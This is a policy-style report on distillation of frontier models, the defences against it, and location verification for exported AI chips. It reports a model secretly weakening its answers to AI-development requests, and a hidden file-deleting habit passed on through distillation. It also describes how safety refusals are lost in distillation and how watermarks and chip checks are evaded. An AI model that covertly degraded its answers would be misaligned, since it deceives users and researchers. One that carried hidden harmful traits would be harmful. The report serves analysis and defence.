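More teaching material does not always improve a student model. In *AgentArk* (2026), researchers trained single models on the discussions of groups of 5, 10 or 20 AI agents. A student with 8 billion weights improved as the groups grew, though by less each time, while one with 0.6 billion could not make use of the longer and more varied reasoning. Adding data sometimes stopped helping or made the students worse.

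The style of the reasoning also matters. In *TraceForge* (2026), student models trained on reasoning rewritten in the style of their own model family scored 21 and 35 points higher than those trained on the reasoning and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest teacher whose terms allowed such training. When the questions and answers were identical, the rewritten reasoning beat the original teacher's reasoning by only 3.7 and 7.1 points, so most of the larger gap probably had other causes.

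### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

A serious developer would keep training a model after copying it. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used the same mathematics questions to train models from several families by distillation, by reinforcement learning, or by one followed by the other. In almost every case, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone, and the combination beat both.

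They explain this partly with a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Distillation increased the number of problems the students could solve given many attempts. The loss function heavily penalises a student for assigning a low probability to something the teacher often writes, so the student spreads its probability over many approaches, including some that fail. Reinforcement learning then concentrates that probability on the approaches that work. It has nothing to strengthen if the student never succeeds, so a few copied examples can be very useful at the start.

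DeepSeek reported the opposite in 2025. Its student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME after distillation from R1, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning instead scored 47%. The difference in teachers probably explains much of the disagreement. R1 was far more capable than DeepSeek's students, whereas the usual teacher in the Javaheri experiments was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, small enough that some students were not far behind it. The Javaheri experiments may be the better guide for a company whose model is already close to Claude in capability.

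Reinforcement learning also reduced the value of seeing the teacher's full reasoning. Students trained on reasoning reconstructed from Claude Sonnet 4.6's and GPT-5 mini's summaries ended up performing about as well as students trained on the original traces. Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to combine the two methods only for models with up to 3 billion weights, and they tested only mathematics. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, and much of their commercial value lies in long programming tasks.

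### Do the teacher's safeguards carry over?

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with making a weapon. A student model learns mainly the behaviour in its training examples, and a collection of solved mathematics problems contains no refusals.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) distilled Meditron, a medical model, into a Llama model and tested both on 50 harmful medical prompts. The student gave unsafe answers to 43 of them, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the Llama model before distillation. The student had therefore lost some of its own safeguards without acquiring the teacher's. But the experiment is a weak test of whether good safeguards carry over, because Meditron itself gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the prompts.

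Other experiments had similar results. According to *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more willing to answer harmful requests. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, not the whole model, and used other models to judge the answers. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning about when demographic differences matter but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers inoffensive. Further training on the faulty answers made the student more accurate and less toxic.

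Developers can deliberately teach safeguards to a student model. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher so that it refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless requests, and used it to make students safer, but the students did not start refusing the harmless requests. A Chinese company that distils Claude can likewise add its own safety training. The experiments suggest that it would have to, because Anthropic's safeguards are unlikely to transfer with the copied skills.

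### Hidden traits

A student can also acquire traits that nobody can find in its training data, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original 2025 experiment, researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything suspicious from the lists, then trained a second copy of the same model on them. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that this work did not establish how the effect's strength depends on how badly the teacher is compromised.

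*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested a more dangerous trait, a habit of deleting files. The students learned from records of the teacher carrying out apparently safe tasks. When both models had 8 billion weights, the students chose deletion in 35.5% of tests, compared with 1.2% for the baseline. At 32 billion weights, the effect was smaller but still clear (22.8% compared with 6.6%). Results for the smallest models ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs, so a single run in which the student rarely chose deletion would not prove that the teacher was safe.

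In the original experiments, the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different underlying models. A Chinese company's own model is therefore unlikely to pick up hidden traits this way if it is trained on Claude's answers. The risk is greater when a developer distils its own large model into a smaller, related one.

### What the answers cost

Anthropic's February disclosure covered about 16 million exchanges but did not give their length. If each had 2,000 output tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, which would cost $480,000 at $15 per million, the list price of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models at the time. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The buyers may also have paid less than the list price, since resold access to Claude costs 70–90% less, according to Lawfare.

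| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at list price | Cost at a 70–90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 billion | $480,000 | $48,000–$144,000 |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | $2.4 million | $240,000–$720,000 |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | $6 million | $600,000–$1.8 million |

These figures leave out the cost of the requests themselves, which is usually smaller. Even the lowest total is about eight times the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates are enough to distil R1.

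In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads CSET, puts the cost of training a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The $480,000 estimate is about half a per cent of a $100 million training run. Development as a whole costs far more, because companies also pay for experiments and failed attempts. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing at three companies, including MiniMax and Zhipu. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites Epoch data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024.

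But half a million dollars buys only training material. The buyer still has to train an underlying model, select and clean the answers, and run its own reinforcement learning. The copied answers cost half a per cent as much as the original model, but that figure leaves out these other costs of making a copy.

### Shortcut or supplement

Some people regard distillation as a major shortcut because of the resources it saves. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that Chinese companies' apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone, though it concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign helped. Epoch AI roughly estimates that matching the R1 students' scores without distillation would take several times as much initial computing for GPQA and over a hundred times as much for MATH. Across a broad range of abilities,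 Epoch AI thinks distillation requires a few times less computing, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but not close it.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert adds in Interconnects that buying a model's answers lets a company use someone else's chips. A Chinese developer with money but too few GPUs can get Claude to generate and refine its data more easily than it can smuggle servers. Lambert still doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese companies' progress. He notes that answers from a better model sometimes make a student model worse, and that learning how to use them is itself a research problem.

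The argument that distillation is only a modest supplement rests mainly on reinforcement learning. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that copied reasoning mostly gets reinforcement learning started, while the large gains come from the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that this starting step is optional by training R1-Zero, a version of R1, without any reasoning examples, although R1-Zero was less efficient and its writing was harder to read. The post also compares distillation with American companies' practice of paying experts to write out solutions. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but copying a model is cheaper. Zyphra trains on other models' outputs, so its developers have some interest in defending the practice.

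Toner told senators there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that this was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. In her view, companies can use distillation to speed up or replace some stages of development, but not to steal a whole model.

A shortage of good data may explain why some companies copy more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers need distillation most, because large technology companies have data from their other businesses. It noted in June 2026 that Anthropic had not accused any of the large companies of distillation. Anthropic accused Alibaba the same month, and in September attributed more exchanges to it than to any other company. Either Alibaba's shopping and payment records are a poor substitute for worked programming tasks, or a company will take cheap data whether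 or not it needs it.

Test scores cannot settle the dispute. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that wants tougher action, uses an index combining more than 50 tests. On that index, the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. American agencies say large-scale distillation was under way the whole time the lead was growing, so it evidently did not stop the gap from widening. But the gap might have widened further without it, and SCSP acknowledges that the scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from copied ability.

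A distilled model can overtake its teacher if its developer adds enough reinforcement learning or combines several teachers with different strengths. The White House's April 2026 memo said that covertly distilled models do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, citing the computer-security skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

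The number of exchanges needed for a real benefit is also uncertain. Interconnects calls the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February negligible for a large model. Yet s1 used 1,000 examples, and Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 as enough for a successful attack if they bring a real improvement in dangerous skills, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Small sets can make a large difference to a student model that has never learned to reason at length. DeepSeek's models could already reason this way, so each example probably helped them less.

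Researchers have trained models with and without a teacher's answers, given both the same reinforcement learning, and compared the results, but only with small models and in mathematics. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot appears to have published such a comparison at full scale, though either could make one, and a small difference would support their claim that they don't depend on American models.

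## Experiments on defences: detecting and spoiling distillation

Outside researchers have mostly tested defences that alter a model's answers or examine a student model after it has been trained. They cannot easily test identity checks or traffic monitoring, because only the developers have the account records.

### Checking customers

In February 2026 Anthropic, which already blocked customers in China, said it had tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the kinds people had most often opened fraudulently. It did not say how many sign-ups the stricter checks had stopped.

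Since resellers use false identities, the checks probably make access more expensive without preventing it. They also inconvenience students and small companies, who may have few identity documents. The regional block pushes some ordinary Chinese programmers towards resellers, where their harmless requests make the distillers' requests harder to detect.

### Watching the traffic

A single request seldom reveals distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which looks ordinary until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic has therefore built classifiers that sort traffic into normal and suspicious, as well as tools that look for accounts acting together. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*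 (2026) lists other warning signs from the September advisory, including accounts that run continuously and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately.

Legitimate customers can behave in the same way, for example when a company leaves a coding program running overnight. Even a small error rate matters, because distillers are rare. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts and 25,000 of them belong to distillers, which is close to the number of fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure. A detector that catches 95% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 23,750 distillers' accounts and 99,750 innocent ones, so only about 19% of its flags would be right.

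| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Distillers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,750 | 99,750 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 23,750 | 9,975 | 70% |
| 0.01% | 23,750 | 998 | 96% |

A second test with the first row's error rates would also raise the share to 96% if the two tests' mistakes were unrelated. The mistakes would probably be related, since a busy legitimate customer may look suspicious on both tests. Staff could review the flagged accounts before the developer bans anyone, but in the first row they would have more than 120,000 to review.

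Detection can also come too late. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but a distiller keeps any answers it saved before being banned. Javaheri and colleagues think developers mostly recognise distillation in hindsight. They recommend research on methods that examine many related requests together and act in real time, which is hard when the requests come from many accounts in different places.

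### Hiding the reasoning

Showing customers only a summary of the reasoning gives less protection than it appears to. In one test by Javaheri and colleagues, a weak model with 3 billion weights could expand summaries back into useful reasoning. A student model trained on the expanded reasoning lagged behind one trained on the original traces, but caught up on the harder mathematics tests after reinforcement learning. The expanded reasoning only had to teach the student enough for reinforcement learning to build on, so it did not have to match the original.

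A developer could make the summaries and answers less informative, but that would also make them less useful to ordinary users. For example, a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a distiller who wants to teach a model to write proofs. Summaries still have other uses, such as keeping a model from revealing memorised passwords in its reasoning.

Withholding answers works better when the developer limits it to one dangerous subject. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards reportedly defeated Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's skills in that area. Javaheri and colleagues consider the restriction a sensible trade-off, although it also affects security professionals who defend computer systems.

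### Making answers bad teaching material

A developer can instead show the reasoning but choose its words so that a student learns little from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed the best-known method. A language model normally picks each token according to its probability. Their method adds a second term to the score of each possible token v:

score(v) = log p(v) / T + λ × Δ(v)

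Here p(v) is the teacher's own probability for the token, T is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Δ(v) estimates how much a student would be harmed by learning that token. The developer doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in:

Δ(v) = [log p_worse(v) − log p_proxy(v)] / ε

To get p_worse, the developer works out which change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors on a chosen task, then makes a copy of the proxy with its weights shifted by a tiny amount ε in that direction. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, Δ is positive, and a student that trains on the token will tend to move in the same direction.

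Suppose the teacher gives two possible next words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and Δ is −1 for the first and +1 for the second. With λ at 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 36% and 64%. The teacher now usually writes the second word, which is worse for the student but was already plausible at 40%.

Savani and colleagues tested a teacher with 7 billion weights, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student on mathematics problems. With the defence on, the teacher still solved 70% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, while the student did worse than it had before distillation. Raising the sampling temperature harmed the student as much only when it also cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The defence worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families.

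But the distiller in this test did nothing to counter the defence. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, repeated the test with the same models and data. The altered reasoning often contained repetitive text, and simple cleaning before training raised the student's accuracy well above the original result. They argue that a claim about such a defence means little unless it specifies how many requests the distiller can make, how many different questions it has and which API features it can use. They also note that *The Distillation Game* found these defences much weaker against a student that gives more weight to the most useful traces.

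Javaheri and colleagues tested the defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%, and trained the student with reinforcement learning after distillation. At the two lower strengths, the student was worse after distillation but almost caught up with a student of an undefended teacher after reinforcement learning. It also did better than a student that had skipped distillation, so even the spoiled answers had helped. At the highest strength the damage lasted, but the teacher was so inaccurate that nobody would have paid for its answers. Even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a commercial service.

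Later methods try to hinder distillation without making the output worse for customers. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning. The rewritten traces were much less useful to students, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method that removes passages where the teacher talks to itself. These passages contain many tokens that a student does not expect, and such tokens change the student's weights most. A human reader will hardly miss the passages because they contain little actual reasoning.

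A correct final answer does not show that customers lose nothing. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers must also test whether the altered reasoning is fluent and usable. According to Libon and colleagues, the experiments by Ma and colleagues had the same gap as the original test of antidistillation sampling, because the simulated distiller asked each question once and trained on whatever answer it received.

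### Secretly weaker answers

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a less technical version of the same idea, in which developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A developer might shorten the reasoning, reach the correct answer by a different route, vary the style or switch the account to a weaker model without saying so. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to the output, though stronger noise makes the answers less accurate.

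Developers already use some hidden countermeasures. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, showed that Anthropic's API could silently add fictitious tools to a session's instructions, presumably so that a student model trained on recorded sessions would try to use tools that don't exist.

Judging by the experiments with reinforcement learning, correct but differently worded answers may not hinder a distiller much. A distiller would learn less from a weaker model's answers, but could notice the drop in quality. The agencies say that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

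Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows how customers may react. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, according to the model's 319-page system card, the model would deliberately weaken its answers when people asked for help developing advanced AI, without telling them. The restriction covered AI development in general, not only distillation, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage", and several researchers said it would hold back science.

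Anthropic apologised the day after the model's release. Fortune (2026) reports that the company decided to send flagged requests openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and to give API customers a reason. Anthropic also warned that it might flag more harmless requests while it refined the system. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

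The objection to hidden weakening is that paying customers expect a service either to do the work or to refuse. A customer who unknowingly gets a worse answer may build it into a product, and a researcher comparing models may publish false results. A company that opened its accounts with false names and stolen cards has little right to complain of deception. The agencies defend the secrecy, according to SecureWorld, because a distiller who learned of the switch could find a way round it. They also want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes.

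That reply is convincing when a developer has proof of fraud, but much less so when it has only a classifier's flag. In the base-rate example, four out of five people who secretly received worse answers would be innocent. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the recommendation as applying to "high-confidence" malicious requests, but the advisory's summary uses the looser standard of "suspected" attempts. The exemption for researchers also helps only those the developer knows about, so someone who tests a model through an ordinary account to avoid special treatment would not get a warning.

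Weakened answers can mislead a reseller's innocent customers even when the reseller has been correctly identified. If Moonshot forwarded its users' questions to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, those users would have received any weakened answers. An open refusal or a usage limit would alert the distiller but would not mislead anyone.

### Watermarks

*DistillGuard* (2026) points out that a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's output, is meant to detect distillation rather than prevent it. In a common design, the developer makes the model slightly favour tokens from a secret list. If the list covers half of the vocabulary, 1,000 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 500 from the list, with a standard deviation of about 16. A text with 580 would be about five standard deviations above the average, which is very unlikely by chance. A student model trained on enough marked text may pick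 up the same preference, which the developer can then check for by questioning the student and counting the listed tokens in its answers.

Users should hardly notice a watermark if the model only chooses between words that fit equally well. Ma and colleagues put watermarks into their rewritten reasoning and detected them in student models with essentially no false alarms. A company that has not copied anyone is therefore unlikely to be wrongly accused, but the result does not measure how many distillers would escape detection by changing the text first.

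Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) note in *Asking Back* that paraphrasing the collected answers can remove a watermark based on word choice while leaving the knowledge intact. They propose putting the watermark in how the model interacts with users instead, hoping it will survive rewording. No watermark can help with answers that a distiller collected before the developer introduced it.

### Testing a suspect model

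Without a watermark, an investigator has to look for other traces of the teacher model. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as a rival's model, but such misidentification is only weak evidence of distillation.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, use a statistical test to decide whether a suspect model was distilled from a teacher. They train two groups of "shadow models", one on the teacher's reasoning and the other only on reference answers to the same kind of task. They then measure how well each model, including the suspect, predicts the teacher's reasoning, and check which group the suspect's score resembles. In a small trial with a Qwen teacher and Llama suspects, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, meaning it should wrongly flag about 2% of independent models.

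The trial used suspect models with 3 billion weights, and the researchers knew how those models had been trained. An investigator of a commercial model would have to guess its training methods and train comparable shadow models, at far greater cost. A 2% error rate is also high for an accusation that could lead to sanctions, since officials who tested models from 100 innocent developers would expect to accuse two of those developers.

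Other tests need different kinds of access:

- *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) builds on the fact that a model usually predicts text it trained on better than text it has not seen. It uses this to judge whether a suspect trained on another model's output.
- *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) requires the student's weights but not the teacher's. It generates artificial queries, scores the student's responses and applies a decision rule. The researchers tried it on image generators with known teachers, among other models.
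- *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) needs only the answers of both models. It trains imitations of the teacher and the suspect, each divided into many specialised parts or "experts", and compares which experts become active for mathematics, programming and other subjects.

The first two could suit Chinese models with published weights, such as DeepSeek's R1. But a real company may combine answers from several teachers with its own data and then apply a lot of reinforcement learning, all of which could make the traces harder to detect. DeepSeek's pretraining data also included OpenAI answers from public web pages, so a test might detect OpenAI's text in a model whose developer never collected it deliberately. Even a reliable positive result would show only that the suspect had trained on the teacher's output. To prove fraud, an investigator would still need account or payment records showing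 how the company obtained that output.

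## Engineering analysis: can a chip prove where it is?

Officials usually check where an exported AI chip is by reading the buyer's paperwork or visiting the buyer. Smugglers can get around both checks, as they allegedly did with dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Location verification would instead measure how quickly the chip itself answers a message from a server at a known location.

### Distance from delay

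The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and using a new number each time stops anyone from replaying an old answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

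A chip that answers a server in Singapore over fibre in 2 milliseconds is at most 200 km away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore, needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer, even through a straight cable.

| Round-trip time | Greatest distance from Singapore | What the reply rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | Kuala Lumpur and everywhere farther away |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | All of China |
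| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Beijing, but not Hong Kong |

A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is, because congestion, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. A chip in Singapore with a poor connection might take 30 milliseconds to reply and look no different from one in Hong Kong.

An operator can get closer estimates by assuming ordinary internet speeds, which are well below the physical limit. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could exploit that assumption by using private fibre lines to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. For example, an operator might assume an effective speed of 100,000 km a second. A chip in Hong Kong that answered a query from Singapore in 26 milliseconds over a direct line would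 then appear to be within 1,300 km of Singapore, and therefore outside China.

The strict limit avoids this problem if it assumes the fastest possible link. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a chip in Hong Kong with a perfect radio link could in theory answer in just over 17 milliseconds. A 2-millisecond reply would still rule out Hong Kong.

Several servers can narrow down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such methods, cites an estimate that "several dozen" servers would be enough for a worldwide network. The result can still be ambiguous near a border. A 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not prove that a chip was in Vietnam, because a 200 km circle around the city includes part of southern China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds;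 Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

### Keys, servers and silence

The method locates the key, so it works only if nobody can copy the key out of the chip. A smuggler who copied the key could send the chip to Shenzhen and leave the copy on a cheap computer in Singapore, which would return prompt, correctly signed answers. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could hold such a key.

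The servers must also be trustworthy, because an attacker who controlled one could report false times without touching the chip or the network. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many servers near high-risk countries and keeping a central register of where each chip should be. Officials could also use the register to investigate chips that stop responding.

However, a chip's failure to respond is hard to interpret. Chips cannot respond while they are being shipped or stored, which can take months. Some lawful operators also keep their machines offline for security. Chips already smuggled into China would probably never respond, since their owners have no reason to install the necessary software.

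Timing also cannot show who is using a chip remotely. The roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta that INF Tech reportedly used from Shanghai would pass every location check, because they were where their owner said they were.

### Tests and costs

Engineers have tried the method on real chips, but there is little public evidence of how well it works against someone trying to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald describe a successful prototype on H100s as rudimentary. Nvidia demonstrated its own version privately in 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* repeats a Reuters report, based on two sources, that Google's parent, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. Alphabet's task is easier because it owns the chips, runs the data centres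 and has no reason to fake the chips' locations.

Estimates of the cost vary, even when they come from the same study. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the total below $1 million over several years, citing Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same study but give a cost of up to $1 million to develop the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the higher figure is a small fraction of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

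### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its monitoring software as an optional service in December 2025 and made it generally available as Fleet Intelligence in May 2026. The customer installs a program called an agent on each server. The agent collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the data cover power use, temperature, how busy the chips and their links are, software versions and physical location.

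Nvidia estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that this estimate is about as accurate as looking up an internet address, which usually gives the right country but can be wrong about the city.

The software was at first a weak defence against smuggling, because a smuggler could decline to install it. Nvidia has since made it compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in the region had to adopt it to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It did not give a start date or, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas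 now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclose any penalties.

As announced, the requirement does not cover foreign companies that buy servers for their own use. Nvidia says the software monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more than that.

Protection also varies by chip generation. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service supports Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but confirms a chip's identity cryptographically only on the last two. For the H100 and H200, the Hopper chips involved in most of the American smuggling cases, Nvidia therefore has to rely more on reports from the customer's server, which a dishonest customer controls.

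Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data, according to Tom's Hardware. The service is meant to let audited customers show BIS where their chips are, so its value will depend on how often BIS audits them and what happens to those who cannot show this.

### Inspections, returns and hidden trackers

Avellar and Grunewald compare timing with other ways to check a chip's location. They rate effectiveness using their own judgement. Nobody yet uses timed replies or return requests to enforce export controls.

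| Check | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Smugglers can forge them |
| Visiting the site | High | Expensive, and a dishonest owner can stage the visit |
| Inspecting by live video | Medium | The owner could send AI-generated video |
| Asking for random chips back | High | Needs a register of chips and somewhere secure to examine them |
| Timing signed replies | High | Works only when chips are installed and online |

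Combining two of these checks can make up for the weaknesses of each. An inspector who asks a server to sign a random number will quickly expose a dummy, which has no chip and therefore no key. BIS can also use timing to decide which of hundreds of sites to visit first.

Under a return request, a buyer would have a day or two to deliver particular chips to an American embassy or trade office. Suppose a buyer has secretly sent a fifth of its chips to China. If BIS asks for ten at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the buyer has diverted only 5%, the chance falls to 40%, and BIS would need to ask for about 45 chips to raise it to 90%. The burden on honest owners should be small, since staff at one American computing centre with 1,056 of these chips already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

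Tracking devices hidden in shipments work while chips are in transit, when timing checks do not. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had put them in selected shipments of servers, sometimes in the packaging or inside the machines. A tracker can reveal a warehouse or route that investigators did not know about. But its battery runs out, and a smuggler who finds it can throw it away or send it on to the declared destination. People in the trade already know to look for trackers, so they are better suited to investigating a suspect than to monitoring every chip for years.

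### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, and the department would study further safeguards.

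The committee's text is looser than the chip-tracking requirement that news reports often describe. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that timed replies are only one of several acceptable mechanisms and that periodic inspections could count instead. The department would choose among them, and could waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company might have time to remove incriminating objects before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, though the department could solve the problem by requiring unannounced visits in its rules.

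The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Lawmakers were negotiating over whether to include it, with other chip measures, in the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support too, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

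In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. The Chip Security Act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless Congress includes it in the defence bill or passes it separately.

### Is it workable, and would it cost sales?

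The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory is better evidence of feasibility, because a company is unlikely to require thousands of machines to run software it thinks is unworkable. But the decision does not prove that the method can withstand a determined smuggler, which is the harder part of the industry's objection to answer.

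Opponents also fear lost sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip bills with the strict export rules that Congress imposed on satellites in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

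Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was already close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, so Huawei's figures are little help in judging how location checks would affect Nvidia's sales. Any lost sales would be in other countries. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf might prefer a chip that does not report to an American company, but most will probably accept the checks until a competitor can supply equally good chips in large numbers.

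### Privacy and added risk

Any software that answers messages from outside gives attackers another possible way in. Designers can reduce the risk by letting the location function only sign random numbers, with no access to the customer's data. Fleet Intelligence sends far more information than a location check needs. Someone who broke into Nvidia's service might learn where a company keeps its chips and how heavily it uses them, which could reveal when it is training a large model. After the 2026 strikes on data centres, some operators may also worry about an enemy obtaining a list of sites. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can check what it collects, but they cannot inspect Nvidia's cloud service in the same way.

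### The dispute over the H20

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, hidden ways for an outsider to access or control the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

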